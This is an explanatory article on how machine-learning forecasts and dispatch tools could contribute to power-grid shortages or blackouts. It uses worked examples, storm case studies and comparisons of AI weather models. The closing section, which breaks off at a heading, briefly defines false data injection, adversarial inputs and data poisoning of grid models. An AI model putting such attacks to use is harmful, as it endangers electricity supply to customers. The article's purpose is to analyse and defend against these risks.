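# Systemic risks from AI in energy forecasting and dispatch

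## How a power system is kept in balance and where AI is used

Systemic risks from AI in energy forecasting and dispatch are ways that machine-learning software could contribute to a shortage or blackout across a whole power system. Machine-learning programs learn patterns from past data, while older software follows rules written by engineers. System operators, the organisations that run high-voltage grids, use machine learning to forecast electricity demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Several are also developing it for decisions that affect the grid more directly, such as how much spare capacity to hold and how much each power plant should produce.

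A risk is systemic if it threatens the functioning of the whole power system. A bad forecast is a systemic problem if it leaves the operator without enough power to meet demand, or leaves the network so close to its limits that a single fault can set off others, but not if it only costs one utility money. Operators can manage a shortage by load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to keep the rest of the system running. But a cascading failure, in which each failure makes further failures more likely, can spread faster than operators can act.

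An error in an AI forecast affects customers mainly through decisions that operators made every day before AI was introduced, so assessing the risk starts with understanding those decisions.

### Why supply must match demand at every moment

Wires store practically no electricity, so generators or batteries must supply as much power as customers draw at every instant. Frequency, the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second, shows whether supply and demand match. The target is 60 hertz in North America and 50 hertz in Britain. Ahmadi's *Volta programme* lists holding frequency at 50 hertz among the tasks of Britain's national control centre.

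The link between frequency and balance is mechanical. Large generators spin in step with the grid. When customers take more power than the turbines put in, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls with them. Too much supply speeds them up. If E is the energy stored in all that rotation, f₀ the normal frequency and ΔP the shortfall in power, then at the start of a disturbance

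rate of fall = (f₀ × ΔP) / (2 × E)

Suppose a 50-hertz grid holds 150 gigawatt-seconds of rotational energy and loses a plant producing 1.2 gigawatts (GW), about as much as a large nuclear reactor. The frequency starts to drop by 50 × 1.2 / (2 × 150) = 0.2 hertz per second. At that rate, it would take six seconds to reach 48.8 hertz, the level at which relays in Britain begin to disconnect customers. Normally the fall stops well above that level, because other generators and batteries respond automatically within those seconds and demand drops slightly. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect through power electronics and add no rotational energy of this kind, though engineers can program some of them to imitate it. A grid that runs mostly on them has less rotational energy, so its frequency falls faster after the same loss and there is less time to respond.

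Frequency shows only whether total supply matches total demand, so a grid can run at exactly 50 hertz while one of its lines overheats. *AI for the Grid*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes grid stability as keeping both voltage and frequency within safe limits through sudden changes, such as the loss of a large generator.

### One day's decisions

Consider an invented grid whose staff are preparing today for seven o'clock tomorrow evening.

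They rely on sensors at power plants and substations, which report voltages, power flows and switch positions every few seconds. Meters drift, communication links drop out, and readings arrive at slightly different moments, so the thousands of measurements that reach the control centre are not quite consistent with one another.

State estimation is the calculation that turns these imperfect readings into one consistent picture of the network. Take a substation that receives power on one line and sends it out on two. The meters show 300 megawatts (MW) coming in, and 180 and 132 MW going out. They cannot all be right, since 312 MW cannot leave where 300 arrive. If the three meters are equally trustworthy, the best compromise moves each reading by 4 MW: 304 in, 176 and 128 out. For a whole network, the program looks for the state x (the voltages at every point) that minimises

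Σ [(zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ]²

where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) the reading that state x would produce, and σᵢ the usual error of that meter. A reading that ends up far from its fitted value probably came from a faulty meter, and the program can discard it. The finished picture goes to the operators' screens, to the software that checks the network for weak points, and to dispatch.

Forecasts use weather predictions, the calendar and recent demand to estimate future conditions on the grid. The *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), a consultation draft from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid of Great Britain, covers national and local forecasts from real time to years ahead. Some forecasts are used directly, and others are inputs to further calculations, for example of power flows. In the invented grid, the forecasters expect demand of 50 GW at seven o'clock and 15 GW of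 wind and solar output. The remaining sources must therefore meet a net load, meaning electricity demand minus wind and solar output, of 35 GW.

Unit commitment is the decision, usually made a day ahead, about which power plants will be running. It has to be made early because a large steam plant that has gone cold may need many hours to heat up. The software takes the net-load forecast and each plant's costs, start-up time and minimum running time, and searches for the cheapest schedule of when each plant is on or off that meets the forecast in every hour with some spare capacity.

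Operating reserve is spare capacity held ready for use within seconds to hours if supply falls or demand exceeds its forecast. Operators have traditionally sized it from experience. NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* describes a method based on statistics of past generation and forecasting errors. NESO has fixed one kind of reserve for a season at a time, varying it only by the hour and between weekdays and weekends. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's load, calculates its reserve quantities once a year. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review of what the technology could do for the company, ERCOT acknowledges that the annual figure could at times fall below what reliability requires. In the invented grid, the operator sets a reserve of 3 GW, and the commitment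 software schedules plants with a combined capacity of 38 GW.

Economic dispatch sets the output of each running plant every few minutes, at the lowest total cost that network limits allow. It uses the latest state estimate, a forecast for the next few minutes and the plants' prices. In its simplest form, the software minimises Σ cᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the output of plant i and cᵢ its cost per unit, while keeping total output equal to the net load and every plant and line within its limit. Optimal power flow is the version that includes the physics of the network. The result is an instruction to each plant, in megawatts.

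At seven o'clock, demand is 51 GW and wind and solar deliver 14 GW, so the net load is 37 GW. The forecast error (actual minus forecast) is +2 GW, and dispatch covers it with 2 of the 3 GW in reserve.

Automatic controls handle whatever happens between dispatch runs, without anyone approving each action. Governors on generators open or close valves within seconds as frequency changes. A central controller sends small corrections every few seconds to bring the frequency back to its target. Protection relays disconnect a short-circuited line in a fraction of a second.

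The time that people have to correct a mistake depends on where it enters. Typical figures for a large operator look like this:

| Step | How often it runs | Time to correct an error |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Every few seconds | Seconds to minutes, before the next state estimate uses them |
| State estimation | Every minute or few minutes | Minutes, until the next dispatch run |
| Forecasts | Hourly or more often | Most of a day for the day-ahead forecast, minutes for the last one before dispatch |
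| Unit commitment | Once a day, with updates | Hours, though each hour that passes rules out more slow-starting plants |
| Reserve setting | From once a year to once a day | Hours, for as long as there is spare capacity to call on |
| Economic dispatch | About every five minutes | Minutes |
| Automatic control | Continuously or every few seconds | None: people can only change the settings beforehand |

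These figures hold only if someone notices the problem. When ERCOT examined odd prices in its real-time market, it traced most of them to erroneous data entering its dispatch software, and some of the problems could go undetected for more than six months. They affected prices and did not cause outages, but they entered through the same inputs the software uses to set each plant's output.

### Reserves and the single-failure rule

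Operators run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single major component, such as a generator, line or transformer. Engineers call this the N−1 rule, because a network of N components has to keep working with N−1. After a failure, operators have to adjust the system, typically within about half an hour, so that it can survive the next one.

At seven o'clock the hypothetical grid has 1 GW of reserve left. If its largest plant produces 1.2 GW, the grid is breaking the rule, because the reserve could no longer cover the loss of that plant. The frequency is still normal and customers have noticed nothing. The operator would start fast gas turbines, buy power from neighbours or pay large customers to use less. If that were not enough, it would disconnect some customers.

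Something close to this last resort happened in the eastern United States in 2022, because of network damage, not forecasting. *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes how a derecho, a long-lived windstorm, affected PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM told the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers before any more equipment failed, because the risk of a cascade had risen. With 16 transmission outages, PJM had to plan for 10 possible further failures and several limits binding at once, but its tools and procedures assumed one possible failure and one limit at a time.

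Operating reserve covers the coming hours, while planners use the planning reserve margin to look years ahead. This margin is the expected available capacity above forecast peak demand, as a percentage of that demand. A system that expects 115 GW to be available for a peak of 100 GW has a margin of 15%. Available capacity can be well below installed capacity. ERCOT put its installed capacity at more than 142.6 GW in August 2025, but solar farms generate nothing after dark and batteries can supply power only while they hold charge. A system that meets demand now can also fall short later. The Texas grid was meeting record demand in July 2026, but Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT*, reported that it could falter when demand doubles by 2032.

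### Where AI sits in the chain

The harm an AI error can do depends partly on how much authority the program has. Some programs supply information, such as a forecast, an alarm or a map of unusual readings. Others recommend an action, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. Still others act automatically, without a person approving each action.

Grid companies use AI more for planning and asset management than for daily operations. CSIS cites surveys by the International Energy Agency in which 70% of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning and 54% for grid development, but only 23% for daily operations such as load forecasting. The operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it for advice. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities hold back from using AI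 where its outputs are uneven or nobody can audit them afterwards.

Planning also receives much of the research money. According to POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects in July 2026, several of them on grid operations. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said at the launch that his models could finish in minutes the studies that now delay connecting data centres by months or years. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, describes ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology working together on machine learning for the same kind of planning. A mistake in a connection study can be expensive, but engineers usually have months to find it.

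The best-documented live uses of AI in the daily chain are forecasts. ERCOT has deployed two. One predicts how much charge the batteries on its grid will hold, both individually and in total, which matters because an empty battery can't supply power when it is needed in the evening. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can cut their use at short notice. Both forecasts update every hour and look two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The tool averages the results of seven kinds of model, most of them built from decision trees, and adds a neural network for some extreme weather. The results inform staff, who consult them on an internal web page when they analyse problems in the market.

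ERCOT also lists among its current uses of AI a tool that searches dispatch inputs and prices for errors like those that went unnoticed for six months. However, its own description shows that the tool was still in development in August 2025 and that a rule-based program was doing the work in the meantime. Claims about savings need similar care. In *How can the energy sector leverage AI to deliver consumer benefits?*, the trade association techUK credits NESO's AI solar forecasts with having already saved about £30 million a year in balancing costs. The Energyst's headline, *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m*, presents the same sum as an expected saving. An estimate made at adoption may have been repeated until it was reported as a result.

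Tools that do well in trials are not always adopted either. PJM's staff tested machine learning on net interchange, the power that flows between PJM and its neighbours. One method performed exceptionally well on some of the borders, and they planned to put it into production. According to Walter and colleagues, the project ended because its volunteers had other jobs and nobody could maintain the model. PJM also dropped a working tool that displayed unusual local demand as a storm crossed the region, because it gave operators nothing to act on.

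Calling a forecast "information" can understate its effect. In the invented grid, nobody approved the 35 GW forecast as a decision, but the commitment software used it, including its 2 GW error, to choose which plants would run. A forecast that feeds an optimiser like this can have more effect than a recommendation that an experienced dispatcher reads and doubts. ERCOT's battery forecast, which appears on a web page for analysts, has less effect than a demand forecast used in the day-ahead schedule, although both count as information.

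Recommendations come closer to the operators' own judgement, and the documented cases are mostly tools that people have built and tested but not put into operation. For reserve setting, NESO commissioned models that suggest an amount, and its control room insisted on an explanation with each suggestion. The Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator*, which is the supplier's account, describes users adjusting the amount on a dashboard that shows how the risk changes, and refers to benefits "once implemented". The design for the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs a grid in the central United States, goes further. *Dynamic Reserve* (2026) sets out a framework in which machine-learning forecasts of uncertainty determine the reserve requirements in MISO's market. Whether this is a recommendation or an automatic action depends on whether somebody approves each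 value.

The 2022 storm prompted PJM's researchers to develop a tool for load shedding. It calculates the smallest amount of load that must be disconnected to relieve several overloaded lines together, and uses machine learning to group local circuits into different options for disconnecting that amount. The tests succeeded, but Walter and colleagues report an internal view that, if PJM adopted the method, an operator would still have to verify each plan before it went to a transmission owner. PJM reached a firmer conclusion about software that read outage tickets to predict when new equipment would go live. The text needed too much preparation, which differed for each company that sent tickets, so people continued to make the decision.

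Engineers elsewhere were considering similar uses. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* singles out five uses based on maturity and interest: forecasting renewable generation, checking whether the grid would ride through a disturbance, managing alarms, visually inspecting equipment, and relieving overloaded lines. The group described all five as part of a human operator's working day.

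Grid devices such as governors and relays routinely act automatically, but they mostly follow fixed rules. Machine-learning programs have been allowed to act automatically sooner on the customers' side. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes two such applications that have come into use in recent years. One continually adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, and the other moves consumption to cheaper hours. RAND researchers modelled their effect during a bitterly cold week in Europe. The building controls more than doubled energy reserves and lowered average costs by about 10%, while shifting demand improved reserves but barely changed prices. These are modelled results for the kind of week when such help would be most valuable.

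Central dispatch is further behind in using AI. ERCOT lists faster optimal power flow only as a potential use. The present calculation takes so long that staff must limit how many situations they study in real time, and a learned approximation might let them study more. ERCOT also expects that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could one day suggest load shedding to operators in an emergency. In Britain, NESO's *The Volta programme* describes a set of innovation projects to bring AI into control-room decisions. In one of them, NESO is working on dispatch with Tapestry, a venture inside Google's parent company (Latief, 2025, *UK’s NESO partners with Alphabet’s Tapestry on Grand Optimiser project*).

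This evidence does not show what operators do in California, continental Europe or China, where markets and rules differ. Britain is fairly clearly moving towards wider use of AI. The UK government's *Interim AI adoption plan* describes forecasting, asset performance and planning as existing uses, and suggests training a model on records of real grid operations to create the "world's most experienced control room operator". In September 2026, ministers were still calling for evidence on the wider plan through the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026).

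## How AI forecasts of demand and renewable output go wrong

In the hypothetical grid, the commitment software chose plants for a forecast net load of 35 GW, which was 2 GW too low. A learned model would produce a forecast like that roughly as follows.

Engineers collect several years of hourly records. Each record pairs what forecasters knew the day before (predicted temperature, wind and cloud, the hour, the day of the week, holidays, recent demand) with the net load that followed. Some operators forecast demand, wind and solar separately and subtract, while others train one model on net load itself. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the past as closely as possible, which usually means minimising the mean squared error

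(1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the actual net load in hour i, ŷᵢ the model's forecast and n the number of hours. The next day the model receives fresh inputs and returns one number for each hour, which goes to the commitment software.

A model trained to minimise squared error tends to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a cold front has an 80% chance of arriving after the evening peak, which would make net load 35 GW, and a 20% chance of arriving before it, which would make net load 41 GW. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 41 = 36.2 GW. Neither case produces that load, and if the front comes early, the forecast is 4.8 GW too low even though the model works as designed.

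Averaging the possible temperatures before forecasting demand can make the forecast worse. Many heat pumps switch on electric resistance heaters in severe cold, so demand rises faster as the temperature drops further. Suppose demand rises by 0.5 GW for each degree of cooling down to −5°C and by 1.5 GW for each degree below that, and that tonight is equally likely to be 0°C or −10°C. At the average temperature, −5°C, demand is 2.5 GW higher than at 0°C. But average demand across the two cases is 5 GW higher than at 0°C. Even an accurate forecast of the mean temperature therefore gives a demand forecast that is 2.5 GW too low on average.

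Wind power forecasts are just as sensitive to errors in the predicted weather. Over much of a turbine's range, output rises with the cube of the wind speed, so wind 10% weaker than predicted means about 27% less power. In very strong wind, turbines shut down to prevent damage, so a wind speed forecast that is slightly too low can lead operators to expect full output from farms that will produce nothing.

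### Average accuracy and the worst hours

The usual measure of a demand forecast is the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the error as a share of demand. A year has 8,760 hours, so an error of 10% in 20 of them adds only 10% × 20 / 8,760, or about 0.023 percentage points, to the annual figure. Someone comparing models would not notice the difference between 2.00% and 2.02%.

A worse forecasting model can have a lower average error. For example, one model might be wrong by 2% in every hour of the year, while a second is wrong by 1.9% in all but 20 hours and by 10% in those. The second model has a lower average error (1.92%) and a lower mean squared error (3.8 against 4.0, in squared percentage points), even though squaring gives large errors more weight. But if demand is 50 GW in those 20 hours, the first model is off by 1 GW and the second by 5 GW. A grid with 3 GW of reserve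 could cover the first error but not the second.

It helps to score forecasts separately for the hours with the least spare capacity and to record whether each error was too high or too low, since a shortage and a surplus have very different consequences. But the sample is smaller than it looks. Twenty extreme hours may come from just two cold spells, and because the hours within a cold spell share the same cause, the test has closer to two independent observations than 20.

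Most claims that AI forecasts beat older methods on the grid don't establish how the forecasts perform in extreme weather. PJM's successful trials on border flows and the savings credited to NESO's solar forecasts are weak evidence about a record cold snap. ERCOT argues that traditional methods often fall short as wind and solar grow, which is a good reason to try machine learning but doesn't show how well the new models work in a storm.

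### Conditions missing from the training data

Distribution shift occurs when changing conditions make new data differ from a model's training data. Rare weather is the simplest case. Most of the models in ERCOT's battery and large-load forecasts are built from decision trees. A decision tree sorts past hours into groups with questions such as "was it colder than −5°C?" and predicts the average of the matching group. If the coldest hour in its records was −15°C, it gives the same prediction at −25°C as at −15°C. A straight-line model's prediction would at least keep moving in the right direction as the temperature fell. ERCOT has added a neural network for some extreme weather, which seems like a sensible response, although a neural network may not extrapolate correctly either.

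Ordinary conditions can also combine in unfamiliar ways. A model may have learned from hundreds of cold days and dozens of holidays but very few cold holidays, when offices are shut and people are at home with the heating on. In January 2026, a cold front reached the eastern part of PJM's territory over the Martin Luther King holiday, according to PJM (2026), and Winter Storm Elliott struck in the days before Christmas 2022.

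Other shifts come from equipment that the operator cannot see. Rooftop solar panels sit on the customer's side of the meter, so their output lowers the demand that the operator sees. If a town uses 500 MW at noon and its panels produce 100 MW in clear weather, the operator sees 400 MW. If unexpected cloud cuts the panels' output to a fifth, the operator sees 480 MW, which is 80 MW more than forecast. Two years later the town has twice as many panels, and the same mistake about cloud produces an error of 160 MW, so the demand forecast has become worse even though the weather forecast has not. ISO New England's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026) puts that winter's peak between 1 and 2 p.m. on 25 January, an hour when panels under a clear sky would reduce the demand that the operator sees.

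Battery output depends more on prices than on weather. A battery that switches from charging at 100 MW to discharging at 100 MW changes the balance by 200 MW, and its owner may change strategy as soon as market rules or prices change. Large customers can be equally hard to predict. Texas bases part of their transmission charges on their demand at four summer peaks, so they cut consumption when they expect one. A forecast of a peak can therefore help prevent it, and the model is later trained on data in which the peak never occurred. ERCOT's review lists forecasting this price-responsive demand as a potential use of machine learning, along with detecting small local generators from drops in a substation's load when the local price rises.

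New data centres have no long record of demand for forecasting models to learn from. Their demand on the grid can also disappear within moments if they switch to their own backup supply, creating an emergency in which the grid has too much supply. A summer assessment presented at the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026) advises system operators to prepare for large computing loads to reduce their demand in response to grid conditions.

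Data centres also make demand hard to forecast years ahead. POWER Magazine reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 GW over ten years, mostly because of AI data centres and the digital economy. NERC cautions that these projections depend on what utilities learn from connection requests and agreements. In September 2025, FERC's chairman asked the grid operators how they forecast load and called forecasting "a critical but often overlooked tool", as Maize reported. Errors in these long-term forecasts affect which plants get built, but there are years to correct them.

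Retraining on recent data helps models keep up with gradual change, and ERCOT acknowledges that its models need continuous tuning because the grid is changing, sometimes very fast. But the newest data may not include a severe storm, and the records that do include one come from a grid with fewer batteries, solar panels and data centres. Engineers can give more weight to data from the present grid or to data from rare weather, but they probably cannot represent both well enough.

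### AI weather models in record heat, cold and wind

Much of the error in a net-load forecast comes from the weather forecast. Conventional weather models use a supercomputer to calculate the motion of the atmosphere from physical equations. AI weather models are trained on decades of reconstructed past weather to predict how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and can produce a forecast in minutes on a single chip. They often score better than conventional models on average. Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether this holds in record extremes, and much of the dispute is about what counts as a good forecast.

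*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each model issued single-valued forecasts from 708 starting times in 2022, for one to ten days ahead. A record was a temperature or wind speed beyond anything seen at that place in that calendar month between 1979 and 2017. The miss rate below is the share of actual records that a model failed to predict, and the false-alarm figure is the share of its predicted records that did not happen. Both cover land outside Antarctica and pool all forecast ranges.

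| Model | Heat: missed / false alarms | Cold: missed / false alarms | Wind: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF (physics) | 47% / 65% | 49% / 46% | 62% / 62% |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% / 50% | 94% / 43% | 96% / 76% |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% / 50% | 70% / 37% | 91% / 68% |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% / 29% | 65% / 22% | 90% / 36% |

All three AI models missed more records than the physics model, largely because of how they were trained. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, as in the cold-front example, and that average is seldom extreme enough to break a record. The physics model calculates one possible course of the weather, which may well include an extreme, though possibly in the wrong place.

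The ranking therefore depends on the penalty for each kind of mistake. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the occasions on which a record occurred, the physics model generally did better, which matches an earlier finding by other researchers. That score ignores false alarms, so it rewards a model for predicting extremes too often. With a score that counts both kinds of mistake, the AI models did better at longer ranges. But this score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and outcome are equally far on either side of the record. A grid operator would want something closer to the reverse, because a false alarm costs money for fuel and plant start-ups, while a missed cold record can leave too few plants running.

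The team also found that the four models' forecasts contained roughly similar amounts of information about coming extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. The models differed mainly in calibration, meaning how well predicted values match what follows. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier paper from largely the same group, recalibrated the forecasts before scoring them and found GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, the most informative in most settings. The raw output of such a model is therefore the wrong input for a utility's demand forecast, but it could be very useful with a correction fitted to past errors.

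AI models that issue many scenarios instead of one number avoid the averaging problem. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with ECMWF's set of 50 physics-based scenarios. They used forecasts for 12 to 120 hours ahead over land in 2022. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. Of these records, 39–45% were hotter than all of ECMWF's scenarios, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. Three days ahead, WeatherNext2 scored 24% better than ECMWF on a standard measure of the predicted probability of a record. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all of ECMWF's scenarios from both 36 and 12 hours before, while the AI models gave substantial probability to temperatures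 near it.

These results are strong, but they depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's own analysis of current conditions. When they switched to its longer historical reconstruction, the AI models' lead became inconsistent, and at some hours the physics model did better on records. The two datasets often differ on whether a record occurred. One contains about 796,000 records and the other 623,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. Against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models did better again, but by a smaller margin. They still missed about half of the station records entirely, with 50–52% exceeding every AI scenario, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's model.

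The study also covers one variable in one year. Its "heat records" include unusually warm January nights, which reduce heating demand, and it did not test cold or wind, the extremes that matter most in a winter storm. Evidence on cold is more mixed. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a 2026 review, cites one test in which an AI model matched ECMWF on European winter cold. It also cites a test of US forecasts more than two weeks ahead, in which AI models beat physics-based ones on average. However, the AI models made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves, which the physics-based models predicted reasonably well. Forecasts at that range do not determine the next day's commitment, though they could affect when owners take plants offline for maintenance.

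### When every area errs in the same direction

A large grid gains some protection from its size, because an error in one area may cancel an error in another. Take ten areas whose forecast errors each have a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 300 MW. If the errors are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of √10 × 300, or about 950 MW. If they are perfectly correlated, nothing cancels and the figure is 10 × 300 = 3,000 MW. In general, for n areas with standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ between each pair, the total is

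σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If the areas' forecast errors have a correlation of only 0.3, the figure rises to about 1,830 MW, nearly twice what it would be if the errors were independent. An operator who assumed independence and sized reserves from the ten areas' separate records would hold far too little reserve.

Shared weather inputs can cause forecast errors in many areas at once. If ten areas use a temperature forecast that is three degrees too warm, and demand in each rises by 100 MW for every degree the temperature falls, each area's demand forecast will be 300 MW too low in the same hour. Using a different demand model in each area would not help much, because all ten would use the same wrong temperature. Someone who deliberately altered the shared data could also cause errors in all ten areas at once.

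AI could strengthen the correlation, although this is an argument, not a measured effect. Most AI weather models still start from an estimate of the current atmosphere produced by a physics-based system. All four models in the comparison by Biegert and colleagues started from ECMWF's estimate, as did the AI models that Wessel and colleagues tested. The models also inherit biases from their historical training data. Forecasts from three suppliers may therefore appear to confirm one another independently while sharing a starting error. Operators already relied on a few weather centres before AI, but their dependence on shared sources would grow if many of them replaced local methods with the same few models.

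### Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott brought high winds and abnormal cold to much of the United States between 21 and 26 December 2022. FERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023) presents the main staff findings from a joint inquiry by FERC, NERC and NERC's regional bodies. At the worst point, 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly out of service across the Eastern Interconnection, the grid covering most of the eastern half of the continent. Operators in the Southeast disconnected 5,400 MW of customer demand, according to POWER Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri*.

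Demand was also higher than operators expected. *Winter Storm Elliott report highlights reliability impact to electric and natural gas* (2023), from the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), a regional body, attributes the disconnections to the combination of unplanned outages and unexpected demand. Plant failures and demand above forecast both draw on the same reserve. When demand is underforecast, it may also be too late to start the slower plants by the time the error becomes apparent.

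The outages were nonetheless the larger problem. FERC reported that nearly 80% of the units failed at temperatures above their documented minimum for operation. A perfect demand forecast would have led operators to call on more plants, and some of those would have failed too. But in January 2025, outages peaked at 71,022 MW while demand across the Eastern and Texas grids reached 683 GW, and operators did not have to disconnect anyone (NERC, 2025). One plausible reason for the difference is how much capacity operators had ready beforehand, which depends partly on the forecast, so it is hard to say how much of the blame belongs to the outages and how much to the forecast.

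There is no indication that AI caused the forecast errors in Elliott, though some utilities have used small neural networks to predict demand since the 1990s, so a learned model may have been involved somewhere. Forecasting was a known weakness long before the present wave of AI. According to the American Public Power Association, the inquiry's early observations included it among the themes that earlier storm inquiries had raised. Elliott was also a shortage that operators managed by load shedding, not a cascade. It shows only that a low forecast can lead to customers being disconnected, and that a learned model that underestimates extreme cold could contribute to disconnections in the same way.

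### Winter Storm Fern, January 2026

In Storm Fern, by contrast, the large forecast errors were overestimates. Before the storm, PJM, MISO and ERCOT forecast peak-hour demand 5–12% higher than it turned out to be, according to the data company FactSet. PJM officials later told one of its committees that they had overestimated demand and that their errors were relatively high, RTO Insider's *PJM* (2026) reported.

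On about 27 January, PJM forecast a record winter peak of 147,976 MW for 30 January, according to S&P Global. The actual peak was 140,049 MW, on 29 January, so demand on the 30th was at least 7,900 MW below the forecast, a gap equal to about 5.7% of the actual peak. PJM made this forecast three days ahead, and its day-ahead forecast may have been closer.

Operators gave ordinary reasons for the lower-than-expected demand. PJM's spokesperson said demand was low on 27 January because the weather was slightly warmer than predicted and schools and other premises remained closed. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) cites increased cloud cover as one reason Texas used less than expected. A model trained on cold weekdays with open schools would make the PJM error, and so might an experienced forecaster, but a forecaster who hears about the closures can adjust the number by hand.

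FactSet also says that operators prefer to overestimate demand, because spare capacity is better than a blackout. A 5% overestimate may therefore be a mistake or a safety margin that staff added knowingly. Shared weather inputs could explain three neighbouring operators erring in the same direction in one storm, but so could shared caution or widespread closures.

The margin was welcome in a storm during which grid operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts, two of them at the highest level. NERC's president, Jim Robb, called the storm a near miss, and acknowledged that it had been less cold than first forecast and that closures had reduced demand. FERC's review of the winter, published in September 2026, found no significant disruptions and partly credited generators committed well in advance, but still listed better load forecasting among the improvements needed. No public account attributes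 the forecast errors to AI, and the machine-learning forecasts that ERCOT had documented by August 2025 covered batteries and large flexible loads, not total demand.

### Remedies

A probabilistic forecast gives a range of outcomes with a probability for each. In the cold-front example, it would give an 80% chance of 35 GW and a 20% chance of 41 GW, so the operator could decide whether to prepare for 41 GW. Running each weather scenario through the demand model, rather than the average of the scenarios, also removes the 2.5 GW bias in the heat-pump example.

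The probabilities have to be right, though. In tests by Wessel and colleagues, record heat occurred 48% more often than ECMWF's raw scenarios implied. A standard statistical correction overcorrected, and records then occurred 28% less often than predicted. But it cut the share of records outside all scenarios to 9–16%, about as low as the AI models achieved. An operator who cannot adopt a new weather model could get a good part of the benefit by correcting the old one. Neither approach would assign any probability to an event that isn't reflected in the inputs or the training data, such as a new data centre disconnecting from the grid.

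Combining several models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If k models have errors of equal size σ and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging seven models cuts the error by 62% if their errors are independent, but by only 9% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Seven models trained on the same records and using the same temperature forecast are probably closer to the second case. If most of them are built from decision trees, those models' forecasts will all level off at the same extreme. A physics-based and an AI weather forecast make a better pair, since in Biegert and colleagues' comparison the physics model tended towards false alarms and the AI models towards misses.

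Disagreement between models may be more useful to an operator than their average. If one model forecasts 35 GW and another 41 GW, averaging them to 38 GW hides the most important information, that the evening is unusually uncertain. ERCOT has proposed a related use of machine learning, which would recognise weather patterns in which net-load forecasts tend to go wrong and give operators a risk assessment.

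Engineers can also change what the model learns to avoid. Let each gigawatt of underforecast cost c₁ and each gigawatt of overforecast cost c₂. Raising the forecast slightly saves c₁ if the actual value turns out higher and costs c₂ if it turns out lower, so the best forecast is the level that the actual value stays below with probability

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If a missing gigawatt costs 19 times as much as an unneeded one, the forecast with the lowest expected cost is the 95% level, meaning the amount that has a 95% chance of being enough. In the cold-front example, using this level raises the forecast from 36.2 to 41 GW, which is enough if the front arrives early but leaves 6 GW unused in the four cases out of five when it doesn't.

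This is a formal version of the caution that operators seem to have shown before Fern, and it has similar drawbacks. If the commitment software adds its usual reserve to a forecast that already includes a margin, customers pay for the margin twice. Keeping the expected value and the margin as separate numbers is cleaner, because staff can see how much of each they are buying. Giving extra weight to the rare hours is riskier still. A model trained mostly on hours when an extreme occurred tends to predict extremes too often, and operators might face something like the physics model's 65% false-alarm rate for record heat. After enough false alarms, they may start to discount the forecast by hand, even when it is right.

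## How manipulated data misleads estimates and forecasts

The forecast errors described so far had innocent causes, such as unusual weather or closed schools. An attacker could produce similar errors by altering the data that grid software receives.

The effect depends on which data the attacker alters. Live measurements feed the state estimate, so an attacker who alters them can give operators a wrong picture of the grid within minutes. Engineers call this false data injection. Forecast inputs, such as tomorrow's predicted temperatures, affect the plan for a particular day. An adversarial input is one altered slightly to make a trained model give a wrong output. Training data shape the model itself. Data poisoning corrupts these data so that the resulting model makes errors later. It can do harm long after the attacker has gone, until engineers retrain the model on clean records.

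### False readings that agree with one another

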